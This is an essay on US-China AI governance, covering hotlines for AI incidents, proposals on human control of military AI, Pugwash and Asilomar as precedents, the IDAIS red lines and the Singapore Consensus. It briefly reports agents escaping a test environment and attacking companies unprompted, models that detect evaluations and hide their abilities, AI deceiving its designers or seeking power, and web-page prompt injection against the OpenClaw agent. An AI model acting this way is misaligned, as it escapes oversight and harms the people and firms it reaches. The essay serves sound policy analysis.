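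In an AI incident, someone in Washington must know whom to call in Beijing, and the person who answers must understand the message. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, working in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Sun wants designated contact points and agreed categories of incident. Even so, engineers who can read the logs will be of little use in the first hour if they need a minister's permission to discuss them.

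Officials have to choose what to tell the hospital, which needs to know when the agent got in, which machines it reached and how to cut it off. But the agent may have used an unknown flaw in software that thousands of American hospitals also run. Until someone fixes the flaw, explaining the break-in would also show others how to repeat it. Officials could tell the hospital which systems to disconnect without describing the flaw, though its engineers might then be unable to tell whether the agent was gone.

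Chinese officials would have similar worries when their own companies' agents caused the trouble. Chu told her audience that contact lets Americans understand Chinese vulnerabilities and perhaps learn how to exploit them, which is a good reason for Beijing to disclose very little. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

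Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the story, since a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also call it an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks an AI hotline could be a step in the right direction, but says it is unclear how either government would show the other that no deliberate attack was under way. According to an essay in China-US Focus, people assume the worst about anything unclear when trust is low. Each country is already suspicious of the other's AI models. CISS, the Tsinghua security centre, recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported a supposed backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. US officials have meanwhile considered extra security reviews for Chinese models.

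A warning would probably be most convincing if it arrived before the hospital had noticed anything and helped staff stop the intrusion, because an attacker would have little reason to send such a warning. The company and both governments would have to complete all the earlier steps within hours. In November, Bessent again described a direct channel for serious incidents but did not say whether it was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

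### What Sisson and Jiang recommend

The hospital case is an accident with a civilian model. Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University dealt with military systems in *Advancing human control of military AI*, a set of recommendations Brookings published in September. Both had taken part in the long-running unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua.

Sisson's main proposal is that only humans should have authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell an accident from an order. Her rule would still permit such attacks if a person decided to launch them.

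Jiang wants a red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, in addition to his rule against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, including hospitals. Neither scholar's rule would stop an agent that had escaped its operators, but a government that had accepted the rule could more easily say that the agent was not acting on orders.

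Both sets of recommendations depend on what human control means, which is why Jiang asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, found little clarity on this term or on related ones such as "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025). In common usage, a human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop can only step in to stop it. The difference matters in a cyber exchange that lasts seconds, because a human on the loop could not step in fast enough. According to SIPRI, the lack of a shared understanding is holding back the development of norms.

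Experts have already done some of the groundwork. The Brookings-Tsinghua group published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the purpose was partly to understand why the two sides define terms differently. The glossary doesn't bind either country's military, but negotiators could start from it.

The understanding that Bessent described in November resembles these proposals but is looser. The Straits Times reports that he told CNBC AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Officials could disagree about whether breaking into a power company's computers is a major action. Sisson's rule is easier to apply because it depends on the target rather than the size of the operation, although the governments would still have to agree on which infrastructure is strategically important.

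Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A caller could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The third is probably the most useful, because it lets an officer call before knowing what has happened.

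Neither government had publicly endorsed the recommendations when they appeared, according to The Straits Times. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. The United States divides responsibility for AI among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others, so it is not obvious which office would negotiate a military definition or run the hotline.

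### Whether anyone would answer

The best-known objection to any hotline with China is that Chinese officials have not answered in past crises. Lim and Kok write that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the Chinese balloon that had drifted over the United States. China's silence does not seem to depend on which side is at fault, since it was the injured party in 1999 and the accused in 2023.

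Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer", according to The Straits Times. This makes the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow a poor guide. Diplomatic cables between those capitals took several hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, as China-US Focus notes, and a direct line could cut that delay, but a faster line to Beijing does not help if officials there are waiting for permission to answer.

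Advocates of an AI hotline have known about this problem from the start. Christian Ruhl, a researcher who has studied hotlines, made one of the early proposals in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). Three weeks later, his article "Beijing is unavailable to take your call" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) explained why the existing crisis hotline does not work.

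Some scheduled contacts have worked, and the record looks worse than it is partly because people remember the calls that failed. American and Chinese officers met in Hawaii in November 2025 for twice-yearly maritime safety talks, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. They reviewed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft so that crews would handle future ones more safely. The Chinese navy called the talks frank and constructive, but criticised American naval operations near China in the same statement.

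Regular talks let officials agree on procedures while nobody is angry, though they cannot stop a crisis that is already under way. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for such talks in the title of their article, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The two leaders could, for instance, approve in advance a short list of facts that duty officers may exchange without asking anyone. That would address the delay Freeman describes. But the meeting promised for November may never have taken place.

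In some cases, the channel also needs less from Beijing than the old hotline did. In 2023, the Americans wanted Chinese officials to talk about the balloon. In the Chengdu case, Washington would offer information, and a technician in Beijing would only have to read the message and alert the hospital. The channel would be much weaker if a Chinese agent got into a hospital in Ohio and Washington asked for an explanation.

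### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

People who want binding limits worry that governments will take small steps instead. A president who announces a hotline can claim to have dealt with AI safety while giving up almost nothing. The September summit gives some grounds for this worry, since it produced a hotline but no limits.

Supporters reply that small agreements make larger ones easier to reach. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in 1963 and banned some nuclear tests later that year, though the Cuban missile crisis may explain both agreements. In AI, the modest 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons grew into a broader one if Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, but no published text confirms his account.

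Time is a more serious difficulty. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly, but he doesn't say how officials who had spent a year comparing tests would suddenly agree on limits. Gradual confidence-building may also be too slow if Amodei is right about swarms of AI agents. The usual answer is that a treaty would not be ready by then either, but a few engineers from the two countries might at least have each other's phone numbers.

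The advocates of small steps also disagree about where the steps should lead. Sheehan sees a binding agreement as a bonus and leaves room for one later. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that the dialogue might eventually include red lines and could grow into a wider network of government experts, but they want any such global forum to stay "rigidly non-regulatory". Sheehan's approach could therefore prepare officials for an international meeting on guardrails, while MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome the meeting only if it did not try to set rules.

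## Whether meetings of scientists have moved governments

Advocates of small steps and advocates of a full meeting both count on scientists to influence governments. Chehadé (2024) makes the boldest version of this claim in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, crediting scientists with designing the rules that brought nuclear technology, DNA research and the internet under control. He wants AI scientists to write a similar framework, which governments would enforce only where companies did not adopt it voluntarily.

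Historians give a more mixed account. Scientists have sometimes given governments a workable way to do what they already wanted to do, but it is much harder to find a case where scientists persuaded a government to give up something it valued.

### Pugwash and the nuclear test ban

In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto asking scientists to "assemble in conference" over the danger of nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist, paid for the meeting. They came from both sides of the Cold War, and one was a physicist from China. No government had called the meeting, and nothing the participants signed was binding. But they kept meeting, and the Pugwash conferences became a place where American and Soviet scientists could try out ideas before officials took them up.

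The best known of these ideas is the "black box", a sealed set of instruments that would record tremors without an inspector present. American and Soviet scientists proposed it at a Pugwash meeting in 1962. Both governments said they wanted to ban nuclear tests, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans asked for inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow regarded as spying. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) credits the 1962 meeting and the discussions after it with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

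The idea reached the governments quickly. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy automatic seismic stations and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's negotiators wanted more inspections, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in August 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the others' territory. The scientists had changed what the governments discussed, but the treaty left out underground tests, the only kind for which anyone needed a black box.

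Public fear probably did more than scientists' meetings to bring about the test ban. In 1954 the American "Bravo" test at Bikini Atoll, with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Von Hippel argues in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025) that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and the test ban is his first example. The White House was also ready to listen. Jacobson and Stein's history of the negotiations, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), describes scientists gaining a new base in the White House in 1957, the year of the first Pugwash meeting. The president therefore had advisers who could judge ideas from Pugwash.

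The expert meetings on a nuclear test ban in 1958 and 1959 are a closer precedent for the proposed AI meeting, because governments convened them. In the summer of 1958, official experts from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring posts could detect most nuclear tests. Diplomats began negotiating a ban that autumn. Then new American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. When experts from the two sides discussed this in 1959, the Americans stressed the limits of monitoring, the Soviet scientists defended the earlier findings, and each side questioned the other's data and instruments. American and Chinese experts could also divide along national lines over whether a test result proves that a model is dangerous, especially if the answer would delay one country's model.

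The case for Pugwash is stronger on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American participants argued that a country with good defences might feel safe enough to strike first, so both countries should stay vulnerable to retaliation. According to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, the Soviet participants did not accept this at first, and the Americans worked hard to persuade them. Soviet policy later moved towards this view, but American officials were also making the argument. President Johnson and his defence secretary put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, and he rejected it. Moscow signed the treaty five years later, and it is difficult to separate the scientists' contribution from the diplomats'.

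Scholars disagree about how much credit Pugwash deserves. The historian Paul Rubinson reviewed the research for a philanthropic foundation interested in such dialogues. He found relatively strong evidence that the conferences played a key role in both treaties, according to *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an online summary of his findings. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, are more cautious. They think Pugwash arguably influenced governments indirectly, through the climate of opinion around them, and may have influenced policy directly. *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, a book on the organisation's later years, calls its effect on world politics "modest".

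More research may not settle whether meetings of scientists have influenced governments. The meetings were private, and governments still keep many of the relevant records secret. Participants and people close to them also wrote much of the early history, and they had reason to think the meetings mattered.

Governments also tried to use the scientists. Evangelista and colleagues describe how Beijing controlled its delegation, although Pugwash expected participants to speak for themselves. In the early 1960s the US State Department barred scientists who advised the American arms control agency from holding separate talks with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash. According to the historian Carola Sachse, Eaton told reporters in 1960 that the next conference would be in Moscow because Washington would not admit Chinese physicists. American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet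 hardliners thought it served the West. People who objected to Senator Sanders's Chinese guests in April made a similar complaint.

### Arms control talks with Chinese scientists

The US National Academy of Sciences began talks on arms control with Chinese scientists in 1988. Neither government took part officially, but the Chinese group included people from the nuclear weapons programme who could report to their superiors. The two groups discussed test bans and missile defence for years without agreeing on any policy, but in 2008 they published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in English and Chinese. Brookings and Tsinghua later did much the same for AI.

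China held its last nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September. Von Hippel cites the treaty as an example of scientists' influence. The talks with the academy probably helped Chinese specialists understand how a ban would work and explain it at home. But China completed a series of tests before it stopped, and many other governments were pressing it to sign. The talks likely made the decision easier but are unlikely to have caused it.

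During the 1990s the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories also ran an official exchange, which collapsed after a US House committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. The academy's quieter talks continued. Any official meeting at which American and Chinese engineers share information about dangerous models would be vulnerable to a similar accusation.

### Asilomar and the gene-edited babies

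In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, a new technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. A National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg had organised the meeting. The previous summer the committee had asked colleagues everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments, and they did. At the meeting the participants agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the risk, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

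The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this scheme in June 1976, only 16 months after scientists recommended it. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. This is the clearest case of scientists' recommendations becoming government rules.

Asilomar had unusual advantages. The NIH had set up an advisory body before the meeting at the request of Berg's committee, so officials were waiting for an answer. The scientists had a remedy that let them go on working. They also had a selfish reason to act, because regulating themselves might keep Congress from doing it. Congress considered several bills over the next few years but passed none. Hardly any company had money at stake. Genentech, which built the first large business on the technique, was founded a year after the meeting.

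The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, and in the same years the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that would use the new techniques. Chehadé is right that the guidelines informed rules in other countries, but they were meant for researchers who wanted to avoid accidents and did nothing about a state developing the same technology as a weapon.

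Biologists tried again in December 2015, this time with a Chinese institution among the hosts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Britain's Royal Society and two American academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organising committee concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Days later he presented the work at the second summit, in Hong Kong.

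Chinese government guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting embryos used in research, and the country's leading academy had helped to host the 2015 summit, but neither deterred He. The government acted only after the scandal over the twins' birth. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and since 2021 Chinese criminal law has punished anyone who implants an edited embryo in serious cases. The summit's statement was still somewhat useful, because scientists could condemn He immediately by a standard they had already published. Advocates who want a Chinese scientific body to co-host a meeting on AI should expect it to add prestige but little power to enforce anything.

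### Five dialogues on AI safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the nearest equivalent to Pugwash for AI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first meeting. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists the signatories of that meeting's statement, who were mostly academics. Later meetings also drew company staff. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the statement in Beijing, and a researcher from Anthropic signed those in Venice and Shanghai, according to IDAIS's list of signatories.

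| Dialogue | Main organisers | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, England, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registration of powerful models, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency plans, evidence of safety before release, research on verification |
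| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Protection against deceptive systems, and red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

At Ditchley the scientists wanted governments to define red lines and require developers to shut down any system that crossed one, together with all its copies. They did not say what the lines should be. Five months later they did, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

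1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".
2. **Power seeking.** No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
3. **Weapons.** No system should make it much easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
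4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out attacks autonomously that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Three of these lines concern what a system can do, even if it never does it. A developer would therefore have to prove that a system lacks the ability, and the signatories put that burden on developers. They also said researchers still had to develop tests for the lines. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 came close to the fourth line, since they attacked outside companies without being told to. Whether they caused "serious" losses is debatable, and nobody had the authority to decide because no government had adopted the line.

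The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after agreeing on them. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It does not name the officials or mention any promises they made.

Chinese authorities have since used some similar language. MIRI reports that TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, has listed deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks of AI models. TC260 has also called for vigilance about recursive self-improvement. Xi spoke publicly about loss of control in July 2026. Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who all signed the Beijing statement, help to lead the AI safety institute that China founded the following year. This looks like the indirect influence that Kraft and colleagues describe, in which scientists change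 what officials worry about. However, Chinese officials also read research papers and news reports about AI incidents, so they might have adopted the same language without the dialogues. An expert comment in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* says it is unclear whether China's leaders share the international scientists' fear that a system might pursue aims its designers never intended.

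The dialogues seem to have had better access to Beijing than to Washington. The organisers describe meetings with senior Chinese officials in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. In Venice the scientists met a group of policymakers that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The organisers do not mention a session with serving American officials. By contrast, some of Pugwash's American members kept in close contact with the White House. A government-backed meeting could bring the scientists together with officials from both countries.

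In Venice the scientists asked states to report AI incidents and agree on contingency plans (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024). In a New York Times report reprinted by Portside (*A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins, asked what would happen if someone detected a model improving itself: "who are you going to call?" Two years later Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for such calls. The two governments have come closer to granting this request than any other from the dialogues. But others had also proposed hotlines, and the July breaches gave officials a new reason to want one.

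The London statement in April 2026 was narrower and more practical than the earlier ones. The scientists mentioned loss of control mainly as a later danger and concentrated on criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The statement (in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026) gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. The signatories wanted each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models. They also asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model would be tested and its release delayed, and to put these into a legal compact instead of relying on promises.

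A month later the two governments named misuse by terrorists and criminals as the concern they shared. This closely matches the scientists' statement, but Anthropic had also announced that April what its Mythos model could do, and that announcement alone could have made officials worry about hackers.

### The Singapore Consensus

Governments have also sponsored scientific work on AI safety. Singapore organised conferences in April 2025 and May 2026, and each produced a "Singapore Consensus" on what safety researchers should study. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its steering committee included Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and Xue, so it overlaps heavily with the IDAIS group.

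The contributors are a broader group than any of the dialogues brought together. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. They also include officials from Singapore, India and the European Union, and from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes. Two contributors work at a research academy under China's industry ministry, but none is listed under an American government agency.

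The 2025 edition sorted research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, making society better able to withstand attacks and failures, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They singled out three problems as urgent:

- **Misuse.** AI had raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, so defenders need ways to repair them faster.
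- **Open-weight models.** The contributors estimate that these are three to twelve months behind the best closed models.
- **Models that undermine tests.** Some can tell when they are being evaluated and may hide what they can do. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so researchers need a way to check the supervisor.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent the least access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

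Rivals could agree on all this partly because it does not require any of them to stop doing anything. The contributors say a shared research agenda serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". They also admit that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers lack strong enough reasons to use them. If they are right, more agreement among scientists will not fix the main problem, which is that governments have not made companies use the methods scientists already have.

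### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI and chose Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had the final say over the text, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

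That independence has drawbacks. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that scientific rigour alone will not make governments accept a report's findings, because governments also want their own perspectives reflected in it. Ireland's representative dissented from the interim report, finding its tone "excessively negative". The interim report could also draw only on published sources, so it missed whatever the companies had not disclosed.

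In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes it hard for any of them to disown the findings later. But a full cycle takes five to seven years, and an official could learn very little about the frontier models of 2026 from those of 2021. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend two processes, a fast one that scientists lead and a slower one in which governments help write the report. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel on AI.

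China backed the 2026 edition and the United States declined to, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a blog post critical of Washington. American officials can still learn from the report, but if they have not endorsed it, a Chinese negotiator cannot hold them to its findings. Negotiators at a meeting on guardrails would then have to begin by arguing over the facts the report was meant to settle.

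### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua probably has the best claim of any AI meeting to have influenced a decision by both governments. It began in October 2019 under John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They concentrated on military uses of AI. Participants have said it helped lay the groundwork for the 2024 Geneva talks and for the commitment by Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

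The timing and subject of the meetings are consistent with their having influenced the presidents' commitment. The participants had worked on AI and international security for five years before the presidents made it, and Fu had worked in the Chinese foreign ministry. She also signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, so a small number of well-connected people link these meetings.

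But Washington had announced in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, so the dialogue did not change US policy in 2024. At most, it helped Beijing accept the same principle in public, or helped both sides find words for it. Neither government has published records that would show whether it did. The Geneva talks stalled after one meeting.

### What the effective meetings had in common

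Meetings of scientists have influenced governments most when few parties had to agree, a technical remedy already existed, little money was at stake and officials were interested beforehand. The table compares the clearest cases with AI. Its judgments are rough, and five cases are too few to show which condition matters most.

| Case | Parties that had to agree | Technical remedy | Commercial stakes | Officials interested beforehand | Effect of the meetings |
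|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Three governments | Yes, except for underground tests | Low | Yes | Some |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two governments | Yes, satellites could see the sites | Low | Yes in Washington, later in Moscow | Probably some |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975-76 | One main funder | Yes, containment | Low | Yes | Strong |
| Gene editing, 2015 | Every capable clinic | No, only restraint | Moderate | Too little to enforce rules | Little before the scandal |
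| AI, 2023-26 | A few frontier companies, but many users of open-weight models | For some misuse, not for loss of control | Very high | Partly | Small so far |

AI differs most from the successful cases in how much money is involved. Bengio and colleagues expect investment in AI in 2026 to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. The biologists at Asilomar could pause their experiments without anyone losing a fortune, but an AI company that paused for as long would risk losing customers and investors.

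The more basic difficulty may be the lack of a remedy. The Venice signatories conceded that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control very advanced systems. In their Rome Declaration of July 2026, described in the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, Nobel laureates and other experts called for slowing both arms races. But AI has no obvious equivalent of dismantling a missile. The European Leadership Network's response, *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, points out that governments can reduce and eventually eliminate stockpiles of warheads, whereas AI is already part of intelligence work, military planning and much else.

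Officials have become more interested in AI, and both governments have put it on their agenda. The July breaches may also have alarmed the public, somewhat as fallout did in the 1950s. By von Hippel's reasoning, that should make politicians more willing to listen. But their interest may not extend to scientists' advice, since neither government gave scientists a role in the September agreement.

Even at a well-designed meeting, scientists could settle only some of the questions. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong thinks they can determine which abilities need testing and what evidence a developer should provide before release. She does not expect verification to take politics out of the technology, and where to draw red lines is one of the questions she thinks will remain political.

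Judging by this record, scientists would do best to begin with a problem they can help solve without asking governments to give up much. Screening DNA orders is a good candidate, and the London signatories called it an immediate priority. Companies that make DNA to order would check each request against a list of dangerous sequences before filling it. The method exists, the industry is small compared with AI, and neither government wants terrorists to have a pathogen. A cap on the pace of AI development has almost none of these advantages. Scientists could still recommend one, but they would be asking both governments for a much larger sacrifice than Pugwash or Asilomar obtained.

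## Whether the two countries fear the same dangers

A terrorist with an engineered pathogen would frighten both governments, so a joint rule on screening DNA orders would be easy to justify to either one. A wider meeting on guardrails would also have to cover dangers that the two countries may see differently, such as an AI system that escapes its operators' control. American and Chinese experts publicly describe many of the same dangers, but the two governments' rules for AI companies have much less in common.

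### What experts and official documents say

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements about the most extreme risks of AI from officials, senior academics and company experts. For China, they used Chinese search terms for artificial general intelligence, existential risk and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend).

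People in both countries have worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of such an explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Fang Binxing, who directs a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University, warned that AI systems defending a "right to survive" could end up fighting humans. U.S. Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore.

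These statements show that the fear exists in both countries, but not how common it is. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so officials who dismissed those risks would not appear in their sample. They call their method subjective. They include only about a dozen Chinese quotations and seven American ones, and one of the starkest on the American list comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian testifying to the Senate.

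Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they gathered 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They marked 430 passages about a risk or a way of governing AI. For each subject, they judged whether the two countries' passages mostly agreed (strong overlap), agreed with important differences (moderate) or mostly differed (weak).

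The overlap between American and Chinese documents was at least moderate on every major risk except privacy. It was strong only on systems that perform unreliably and companies that tell users too little about how a system works, which are ordinary consumer-protection concerns that don't require a summit. On dangerous capabilities, which a guardrails meeting would mostly be about, the overlap was moderate. Documents from both countries mention cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but the American ones mention the weapons more often. TC260, the Chinese standards body, added AI-made chemical or biological weapons to a draft safety standard in 2024 and removed them from a later draft. There was some concern in the Chinese documents about systems that copy themselves or evade oversight, but far more in the American ones.

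This comparison has weaknesses too. Two researchers graded each overlap and settled disagreements by discussion, and the team did not formally measure how consistently it had marked the passages. The American sample also depends heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. But Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people, so their results are more useful for judging sincerity than summit speeches would be.

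Both studies describe the situation in 2024. Since then, China has moved closer to what American officials were saying that year, and Washington has moved away from it. Wasil and Durgin noted that China had announced no plans for a formal AI safety institute. Leading Chinese institutions launched one at the Paris AI summit in early 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

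In September 2025 TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers nearly thirty risks. Its drafters warned that terrorists might use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed "circuit breakers" to stop a system in extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the passage on weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI models learn dangerous knowledge in training. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the new Trump administration, meanwhile, was avoiding the word "safety". Vice-President JD Vance said in 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

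### Runaway systems, criminals and forbidden content

Several experts told Olcott and colleagues in September 2026 that the two countries still had different priorities. Americans argue mostly about future threats to human existence and how to control AI, while Chinese regulators focus on current problems such as hacking and politically sensitive content. Executives and investors at leading Chinese AI companies said they had no serious internal discussions about catastrophic risks. One investor in two Chinese developers hardly heard safety mentioned at investors' meetings. The same may be true of many American investors.

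Chinese officials and scholars often treat political order and human survival as parts of one problem. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the internet regulator's website that the 2025 framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Sheehan and Singer think the Communist Party fears AI escaping human control partly because such AI would also escape the party's control. If they are right, the party's concern with staying in power gives it a reason to take that danger seriously.

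China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly there early in 2026, covered both data security and misinformation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. American cybersecurity officials would also worry about leaked data, but they would probably not want an international meeting to decide what counts as misinformation.

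These priorities also affect how each country tests models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, included hazardous chemicals in its 2024 safety tests, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that it filed them under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused instead on how much AI would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already do using the internet. A model might therefore pass the Chinese test by refusing to print a forbidden recipe, but fail the American one by helping a trained chemist work out why a reaction had gone wrong.

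People who fear the same danger can also disagree about how soon it will arrive. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, who helped convene the scientists' dialogues on AI safety, said in a December 2025 lecture that truly autonomous general AI was 15 to 20 years away. He thought the threat of AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks had already risen from low to medium. Amodei worries about AI agents taking over the internet within a year. Zhang's timetable suggests that a meeting should discuss terrorism first, while Amodei's suggests starting with runaway agents.

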